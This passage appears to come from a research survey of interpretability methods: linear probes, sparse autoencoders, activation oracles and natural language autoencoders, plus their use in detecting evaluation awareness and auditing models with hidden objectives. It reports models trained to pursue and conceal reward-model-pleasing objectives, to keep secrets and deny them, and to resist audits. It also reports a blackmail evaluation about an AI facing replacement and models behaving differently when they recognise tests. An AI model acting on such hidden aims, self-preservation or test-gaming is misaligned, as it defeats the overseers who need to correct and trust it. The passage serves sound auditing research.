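A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so much of its accuracy could come from memorising words. A probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and is better evidence that the activations represent grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy for part-of-speech tagging. This is one reason to prefer linear probes even when a more flexible probe scores slightly higher.

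*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the control's assumption that activations can't help with random labels. Its method, which gets the labels by prompting the model, reached 74% on random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, it was the worst method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Activations usually reveal the current word, which is enough to look up a label that depends only on that word.

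A control task also has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can use position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so they detected something besides position.

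A probe can have high selectivity because it detects something that merely correlates with the property, so Barez and colleagues go too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that activations genuinely encode the property. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give an example from a dataset of human and ChatGPT-written texts. A single SAE feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe for the same task was also most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. A control task with random labels wouldn't reveal this problem, because punctuation does predict the real labels in this dataset.

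Even a probe that detects the right property may rely on information that the model doesn't use, as the experiments on Gemma's true-or-false answers showed. This hardly matters for a spam filter, but it does if the probe's score is supposed to explain what the model did.

### SAE features as inputs to a classifier

An SAE computes its feature values from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still make a classifier easier to train. If one feature stands for "ungrammatical sentence", a handful of examples might be enough to find it, whereas an ordinary probe has to fit thousands of weights. The advantage should be greatest when training data is scarce or poor.

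Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They took the activation at the last token from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where ordinary probes did best. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average weights differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with five standard classifiers trained on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

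The researchers imagined someone who trains every available method and keeps the one with the best validation AUC, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improves that person's test AUC. They used this test because picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have favoured SAEs through luck alone. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

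They then made the task harder in three ways:

- For scarce data, they used as few as two training examples.
- For imbalanced data, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- For noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. The validation labels were now unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise.

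They also did worse on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. A user could not have predicted this from an accurate label such as "mentions of living rooms".

SAE features did have an advantage in one case. A widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contains many wrong labels, and a vote among three language models differed from about a quarter of the dataset's labels. When the researchers treated the vote as correct, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as logistic regression, but much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. A classifier that uses only one feature can't easily fit wrong labels.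 But the researchers chose this feature after seeing how it behaved, and logistic regression also helped them find the mislabelled sentences.

### How the baseline changes the result

Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. For the SAE probe, they took each feature's maximum across all the tokens in a text, and for the competing probe, they took each activation dimension's maximum. Taking the maximum makes little sense for activations, because their individual dimensions usually have no meaning of their own.

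Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use all tokens and the baselines still used only the last, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines included attention pooling, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from letting the SAE probes use more of the text than the baselines.

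*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly produced promising results, but the improvement disappeared each time the researchers found a strong baseline.

In contrast, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which classifiers built on SAE features beat probes on safety-related datasets. Gallifant and colleagues used features from many tokens but compared them with probes on the last token. They also used the whole dictionary and converted feature weights to zeros and ones. The different comparisons could plausibly explain the conflicting results of the two studies, because SAE features with pooling may well beat a last-token probe and still lose to a probe with attention pooling. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the studies also differ in models, data and feature selection, so identifying the cause would require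 matching these as well.

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe testing SAEs on a task closer to actual use, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the researchers say take little compute and are very effective. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

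### Labels and dictionaries in AxBench

A user might also skip training and pick an SAE feature by its label. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from existing SAE feature labels, had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each concept, and trained the supervised methods on 144 examples per concept. The test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

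| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model reading the text | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature by its performance on labelled examples, instead of by its label, closed most of the gap to the best methods. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a feature that detected the concept well, but it was often not the one whose label named the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that the low score partly reflects poor labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

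The word-count classifier uses no activations, yet it came within 0.03 of the best method. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model under study wrote most of the negative ones. A trained classifier could therefore raise its score by telling the two models' writing apart. A feature chosen by its label can't learn this difference, so the table may exaggerate how much better the trained methods are at detecting the concept. The texts with related words reduce this problem somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

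Rare concepts were harder for every method to detect. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. They measured F1, which is high only if a method finds most positive examples and raises few false alarms. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE features chosen by label.

Drechsel and Herbold avoided text written by language models. Their 15 tasks include gender, language and grammatical number, and they tested ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They also used labelled examples to choose SAE features. Their score for each property is the worst result from several checks, such as telling French from neutral text and from German, so a detector that confuses similar properties scores badly. Difference of means again detected the properties best on average,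 ahead of the SAE features. For emotion, the SAEs of some models had no usable feature.

### Oracles and deployed probes

An activation oracle can answer a question about a new property without any labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues report that their best oracles matched or beat earlier activation-based methods on all four main tasks, and were the best method of any kind on three. But most of these tasks ask the oracle to name something, such as a secret word, and the ability to give open-ended answers helps more there than on a yes-or-no question.

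An oracle also needs a threshold, as shown by the sycophancy test in which an oracle almost always answered "No". A few labelled examples would be enough to set a better one. With a few hundred, the user could train a probe instead and would not have to decide how to word the question.

NLAs can also serve as classifiers if a second model reads their descriptions. In a classification test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% during training. The researchers add that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their classification tests.

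Probes are attractive for monitoring at scale mainly because they need little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe, which takes far less than running a second language model as a monitor.

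These probes often failed when the inputs changed. Probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones, and training on long prompts took more than ten times as much compute for similar results. Pooling may be part of the reason, since a maximum over 100,000 tokens is much more likely to include a stray high score than a maximum over 100, and a mean over 100,000 tokens can hide a single harmful paragraph.

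### Evaluation awareness, where no one has the labels

Unlike in the earlier examples, no one can say for certain which answers are right when the question is whether a model believes it is being tested. The question matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. A researcher can label transcripts by whether they came from an evaluation, but a probe trained on those labels would learn to distinguish evaluation transcripts from other transcripts, whatever the model believes about them.

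Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to detect when the model thought it was being evaluated. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A grader model then checked each description for signs of this awareness. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions showed such signs. A separate grader looked for awareness that Opus expressed in its own words.

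To test this measure, the researchers changed the situation in three ways.

They first compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with real conversations and coding sessions, which served as controls. The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned in its own words that it was being evaluated. The rate for coding sessions was 4%.

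They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this vector to the model's activations at every layer raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate was the same or lower on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

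### What else could produce the pattern

The rewritten chemistry question illustrates Šekrst and Geld's objection that the NLA's descriptions may only track how artificial a prompt sounds. The original comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and is laid out like an exam question. The grader counted the phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise the style of a question without concluding that anyone is testing it. Rewriting the question removes that style, so the descriptions should mention it less often whether or not the model ever believed it was being tested.

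The comparison with ordinary use has the same weakness, since evaluation prompts usually look more artificial than real ones. The researchers also included a harder control, real conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These resemble alignment evaluations in subject matter, but they don't separate artificial style from belief. Real requests that look like tests, such as homework questions that students paste into a chat, would be a better control. If the measured rate stayed low on those and high on evaluations written to look natural, style could not explain the result.

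The steering test is more specific, because the vector comes from a statement about testing rather than from an artificial prompt. But adding the vector puts information about testing directly into the activations that the NLA reads. An NLA that reported this information correctly would mention evaluation more often even if the model's beliefs had not changed. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the NLA detects the concept than evidence of what the model believed in the unsteered transcripts.

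Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Opus afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because asking directly lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole text and depends on the model's honesty. They also say linear probes might do the same job.

### The effect of checking 50 tokens

The rule that one description is enough makes the measurement very sensitive to rare errors. If each description has a probability q of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one among 50 is

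1 − (1 − q)^50

If one description in 1,000 is wrong (q = 0.1%), 4.9% of ordinary transcripts will contain at least one false alarm. With q = 1%, the figure rises to 39%. Real errors probably cluster, since a conversation about designing evaluations is likely to produce several false alarms, and this lowers the number of transcripts affected.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This sample is too small to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, which would flag 22% of transcripts. The controls are more informative because they go through the whole procedure. But the 4% rate for coding sessions comes from 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%. Flagging 6% of an evaluation's transcripts is therefore weak evidence of awareness, though a rate of 40% would be hard to explain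 as noise.

The same rule can also miss awareness of being tested. The blackmail evaluation tests whether Opus, after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, threatens to expose him. This was the only evaluation where Opus said in more than 5% of transcripts that it might be in a test, yet the NLA gave a lower rate of awareness than Opus's own statements did. The responses run to thousands of tokens, and the remark takes up only a small part. If it takes up 30 tokens out of 3,000, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it about 60% of the time.

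Sampling doesn't fully explain this, because even descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave this unexplained. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### The cost of reading one token

These methods need very different amounts of compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications, one per dimension. An SAE encoder needs that many for each feature, or about 268 million for a dictionary of 65,536 features. Running a language model takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so an NLA that writes a 500-token description needs about 500 × 8 billion, or 4 trillion.

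| Method | Multiplications per token examined | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| SAE encoder, 65,536 features | 268 million | 3.4% |
| Second 8B model reading the text | 8 billion | 100% |
| Activation oracle, 50 tokens of question and answer | 400 billion | 50 times |
| NLA, 500-token description | 4 trillion | 500 times |

These figures exclude training, labelling, the NLA's own prompt and the extra computation that attention requires on long texts. The SAE figure is for the whole dictionary. Computing only one feature from a JumpReLU dictionary takes as much computation as a probe, because each feature has its own threshold. A TopK encoder has to compute every feature to find the largest ones.

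At these rates, describing 50 tokens of a transcript with an NLA takes as much compute as having the 8B model read 25,000 tokens. Running a probe on every token and an NLA only where the probe's score is high takes less. If the probe flags one token in 10,000, the descriptions add about 5% to the compute needed to run the model.

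## Discovering what nobody thought to ask about

Training a probe requires labelled examples of a specific property, so an auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, can't train a probe to find it.

Researchers can use SAEs and NLAs without first naming a property to look for. An activation oracle needs a question, but the question can be as open as "What is this model hiding?" All three methods produce leads that researchers have to check. A probe then becomes useful, because researchers know what to label.

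### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

SAE features lost to simple probes at detecting properties that researchers had already chosen. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that such results need not discourage people from using SAEs for discovery. In detection and steering, the user names a concept and the method has to find or produce it, whereas in discovery the concept is the method's output. They find that the negative results concern known concepts, while the recent successes they survey come from the search for unknown ones. They suggest using SAEs to look for concepts that bias a model's decisions or predict health outcomes.

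A wrong label also does less harm in discovery than in detection. It makes a detector give wrong answers for as long as the detector is in use, but in discovery it only leads to a wrong hypothesis, which the researcher can test and discard. Missing features do more harm in discovery, however, because nobody will know to look for them.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes how Movva and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to generate hypotheses. They trained an SAE for each dataset of texts and fitted a regression that predicts a known outcome from the SAE's features. For example, if the outcome were how many people click on a headline, and a feature labelled "asks a question" predicted higher numbers, that would suggest that questions attract clicks.

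Such a search tests many features at once. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of texts using a dictionary of 16,384 features and keeps every feature that differs at the 1% significance level. About 164 features will pass by chance even if the groups do not differ. The researcher therefore has to confirm each hypothesis on new texts.

Weak results on known concepts still matter for discovering unknown ones, although Peng and colleagues are right that the two tasks differ. In AxBench, the labels often pointed to the wrong feature, and someone searching for unknown concepts also relies on labels.

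### The Russian speaker in an English prompt

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that an unprompted mention by an NLA can be stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes", and a rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the odds are 1 to 20 that a model represents the writer of an English prompt as a Russian speaker. Suppose also that an oracle, when asked about this, answers "yes" in 80% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false. A "yes" then multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 17%. If an NLA mentions Russian in 40% of the true cases and 0.5% of the false ones, a mention multiplies the odds by 80, raising the probability to 80%.

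These numbers are only illustrative, and the advantage shrinks if the researcher decides what counts as striking after reading the descriptions. If the researcher would have found any of 100 different themes striking, and each appears by mistake in 0.5% of descriptions, about 39% of descriptions will contain at least one of them.

In one example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian very early, before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

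They then searched the descriptions of five transcripts for the names of languages. The replies were in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each transcript, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to use it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't just mentioning foreign languages a lot.

The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and later found such examples.

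This is good evidence that NLAs can point an investigation in a useful direction, but weaker evidence that the investigation needed them, because an engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have searched the training data for that pattern anyway. All five transcripts also ended in a language switch, so they don't show how often similar descriptions come before an ordinary English reply.

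Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle. An oracle can also use the content of a question to produce a false answer. When they asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### An auditing game with a known answer

In most real investigations, nobody knows what there is to find. Marks and colleagues (2025) created a case with a known answer in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked others to find it.

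The objective was to please reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The target first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. In tests, the target also acted on preferences that this further training had not rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

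Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three of them found the objective, using SAEs and other techniques. The result shows that such an audit can succeed, but not how much the SAEs contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who found an SAE feature for reward model bias just before the model's midpoint, so an SAE can represent the central concept under the right conditions.

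### Automated audits

Researchers need many audits of the same model to measure what each tool adds, which is impractical with human teams. Bricken, Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that investigates a model through conversation, data analysis and other tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data did not include the documents about the Oxford study. The successful SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. An SAE may also miss a concept that is rare in its training data, or one that the model worked out by combining many documents.

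Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on the same layer, just before the model's midpoint, using general text without the synthetic documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their agent because it lacked knowledge of the original game. They varied which tools the agent had and which training data it could search.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports. To succeed, a report had to establish that the target knew about reward model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits.

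| Data the agent could search | Without an SAE or NLA | With the SAE | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable success | No reliable gain | Could find the root cause |
| First-stage data only | Did well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| All training data | Did worse than with first-stage data only | No reliable gain | Higher win rate |

When the agent succeeded without training data, it typically first got the target to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA across the reply and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward model bias.

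The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward model bias. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found either. It helped mainly by connecting a habit the agent had already noticed with the idea behind it.

The agent did worse with all the data than with only the first-stage data because it expected the problem to come from later training and searched mostly there. With only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the synthetic documents almost immediately, so a plain text search was enough and the NLA was almost a distraction.

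The grading may have favoured the NLA a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Bricken and colleagues' grading instructions to give more credit to evidence from inside the model, because they thought the original grader undervalued it. They adjusted the instructions until the grades matched their own on 22 reports, then used the final version to grade every run. The new instructions also give more credit to SAE evidence, but an NLA description that contains the words "known reward model biases" meets the criterion more directly than an active SAE feature for chocolate does.

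### What the reading model already knows

The SAE and the NLA learned from the same kind of text, but only the NLA began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about the Oxford study. Its descriptions sometimes named the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out this hidden knowledge.

An NLA's explanations could mention the study because of knowledge in its own weights, regardless of the activation it receives. But the activation seems to matter too, because explanations from NLAs that read a later layer left out the central concept, though they often mentioned specific biases. If these NLAs also began as copies of the target, their weights held the same knowledge, yet it didn't appear in their explanations. A direct test would be to run the successful NLA on activations from a model that wasn't trained on the documents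 and count how often its explanations mention the study.

An auditor may not care whether the knowledge comes from the activation or the weights, since both belong to the model under investigation. But if the weights are the main source, other kinds of fine-tuning might elicit the same knowledge with less compute.

Training an oracle from the target model can also make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle was much less likely to name a hidden word if it had started from a model hiding that word. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in small models with either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. They trained one oracle from a model of each kind and a third from a model with neither trait. The Italian food oracle was worse than the other two at detecting a preference for Italian food, but it could still detect the submarine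 fixation. The submarine oracle was worse at detecting the submarine fixation, but it could still detect the food preference.

They offer a simplified explanation. For a model with a trait, an activation on text x is roughly

h(x) = μ + d(x) + q(x)

where μ is the average activation, d(x) reflects the text and q(x) reflects the trait. The oracle's training questions are about the text, so the correct answers depend on d(x) and never on q(x). If q(x) is there throughout training, the oracle learns to ignore it. An oracle trained from a model without the trait never learns this.

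This explanation may also account for the NLA's success. An NLA has to reconstruct the whole activation, so if q(x) varies from token to token, describing it reduces the error. The NLA would still miss a trait that shifts every activation by the same amount, because the reconstructor can learn a constant without the description. No one has tested this directly.

Fornasiere and colleagues call their experiment a worst case because the oracles started from models that fully expressed the trait. But an earlier version without the trait may not exist if the trait develops gradually or during the first stage of training. They recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle works when it starts from the model under study.

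### Secret words and simple prompts

Models trained to keep a secret provide a smaller test with a clear right answer. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They fine-tuned others to assume that the user is male or female but deny knowing it. They also fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B to follow encoded instructions without revealing them.

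Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the activations from prompts meant to elicit the models' secrets. The oracle identified 21% of the secret words, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method, which was based on the logit lens. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

The best method without access to activations started the user's next message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third.

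Balasubramanian and Feizi tested an oracle for the same model on the same 20 words and got 80%. They asked the model for hints instead of trying to extract the word, read the activation at a token just before the reply, and accepted related guesses such as "music" for "song". Bersia and Gaintseva's 93% came from a different model and from activations recorded while it was giving hints. These percentages depend on the prompts, token positions and scoring rules as well as the oracle, so only methods tested in the same way can be compared.

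Balasubramanian and Feizi did compare several methods on the same models:

| Method | Secret word | User's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 80% | 91% |
| Retrieval from a database of activations | 73% | 94% |
| SAE | 51% | 72% |

For gender, the SAE did no better than chance unless its features were limited to those whose labels mentioned gender. The 72% therefore measures how well an SAE can detect a property someone has already named, not whether it can discover one.

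### Looking up similar activations

The retrieval method in the table, called HARP, requires no training. Balasubramanian and Feizi recorded about 26 million activations from 3,900 documents and stored each in a database with its surrounding text. An AI agent receives an activation but not the text it came from. It looks up the most similar activations in the database and reads the texts stored with them to find what those texts have in common.

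If the texts are mostly about music, for example, the agent averages their activations to get a direction u of length 1. It then removes this direction from the activation a:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

The agent searches again with a′ to find the next theme. If a = (3, 1) and u = (1, 0), then a′ = (0, 1), and a second theme that the first had masked can determine which texts the search returns.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on summaries of US bills and short Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations across each passage and used each method to list five main concepts. HARP's lists covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as those from an SAE or an oracle. Of the oracle's concepts, 24% for bills and 31% for Wikipedia passages were near-duplicates.

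They argue that an SAE or an oracle is like a lossy database, because training compresses a large collection of activations into a dictionary or a set of weights. Anything rare in the collection may be lost. HARP keeps the original activations, and a user can add more.

HARP did badly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal texts. It improved once the researchers added some, whereas an SAE or an oracle would have needed retraining. But the researchers knew that the passages were legal, and an auditor looking for an unknown trait may not know which texts are missing.

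For the secret words, a single search recovered most of the oracle's performance. Balasubramanian and Feizi see this as direct evidence that the oracle's advantage on this task comes largely from retrieval. The oracle may still reach the same answers in a different way, but the result shows that ordinary secret words are a poor test of whether an oracle can do more than retrieval. HARP needs several calls to a language model for each activation, so it suits close study of a few activations better than monitoring.

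### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If a behaviour appeared during fine-tuning, an auditor can compare the model with its earlier version to narrow the search to what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. The auditor can describe the change with SAE features or in words.

Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used SAE features to study emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that the team selected the features whose activity differed most between the model before and after this training, then steered with each one to see whether it affected misaligned behaviour.

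A feature can change a lot without causing the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore developed a method that needs only one model. They collect good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimate how much each answer depends on each feature:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g shows how small changes to the activation affect the loss, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. For example, if (a − ā) · d = 2 and g · d = −0.5, then δ = 1, so setting the feature back to its average would raise the loss by about 1. A feature twice as far above its average would still have δ = 0 if g · d = 0. The features whose δ differs most between bad and good answers are the ones to test by steering.

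They applied this to a model trained to give inaccurate health information and to another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first for both. Steering a model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

This feature activated most strongly on political arguments, so the usual method might have labelled it political commentary. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

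This is one of the clearest successes for SAEs, because the dictionary provided a cause that the researchers had not named in advance, and steering confirmed its effect. However, they already knew the two behaviours and could sort answers into good and bad. They compared the selected features with random ones and with those from the older method, but not with a difference-of-means direction, which might have steered just as well.

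In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They used Patchscopes and the logit lens to turn these differences into lists of words, and steered the model with the same differences to produce text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs neither a dictionary nor sorted answers. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and steering turned unrelated answers into recipes.

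They gave these ADL results to an AI agent that could also query both versions of the model five times. Across 33 fine-tuned models, it identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 queries and no ADL results did so in 39%.

The newest version of this approach describes the difference in sentences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-keeping version and gave the result to a released NLA. Because the NLA had been trained only on ordinary activations, they first checked that it could handle sums and differences. For example, given the activations for "king" minus "man" plus "woman", it should mention "queen". Across about 30,000 such puzzles, 80–87% of descriptions at the best token position contained the right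 word.

The NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, even from prompts unrelated to the secret. The most informative tokens often came before the user's message, so the models did not need to write anything. Fornasiere and colleagues tried unrelated prompts without subtracting the original activations, and none of their oracles could name a secret word. They used a different model, but subtraction probably makes a large difference.

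As a control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often each secret word appeared in the NLA explanations for models with a different secret word. Most words appeared mainly for the right model, but "book" appeared for nearly every model, so its appearance is weak evidence that a model's secret word is "book".

They also compared four methods on versions of Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned on harmful advice. A language model graded each audit from 1 to 5:

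| Subject of the bad advice | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing. The agent that read them treated the repeated opening as the main finding. Some of the NLA's disadvantage may therefore come from the style of its descriptions rather than from what it can detect.

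The researchers tried further training on differences with two models. It raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma-3-12B. This training rewarded the NLA for naming a secret word, so it improves the search for a known kind of secret more than open-ended discovery.

A released NLA also stops working if the model has changed too much. For a version of Qwen trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, reconstruction was too poor for the NLA to be usable.

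### Why the test models may be too easy

ADL works so well partly because of how researchers make their test models. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's value. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse for all three models they tested but improved predictions on ordinary text for two of them, which suggests that the models had overfitted.

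Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A method that finds the subject of a narrow fine-tune may therefore fail on a model that learned an unwanted behavior during broad training.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the test harder. With one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama-3.2-1B, so an auditor could fail because there was less to find.

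Karvonen and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They fine-tuned six models on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and only one became misaligned outside the subject of its training. Their oracle did about as well as ADL on these models, but ADL had the higher average on the models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested. The difference in training data may be one reason, though the studies also used different models.

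*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours such as excessive deference, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalties. Asking the models about these behaviours doesn't reveal them. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

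One argument for reading activations anyway is that a deceptive model may be able to control its replies more easily than its internal states. To test this, researchers would need models that try to evade both the tools that read activations and the tools that rely on replies, and it is hard to make such a test fair.

In AuditBench, models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Training models to resist auditing made them even harder to audit. The model that the NLA helped expose had learned about reward models from synthetic documents, so an NLA might do worse on a model that acquired its objective another way.

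## Predicting and changing what the model does

If an explanation gives the real cause of a model's behaviour, it should help people predict what happens when that cause changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three tools that read activations help with such predictions. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and his three co-authors helped develop NLAs, so the team had no motive to make the tools look bad.

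### Prompt edits as ground truth

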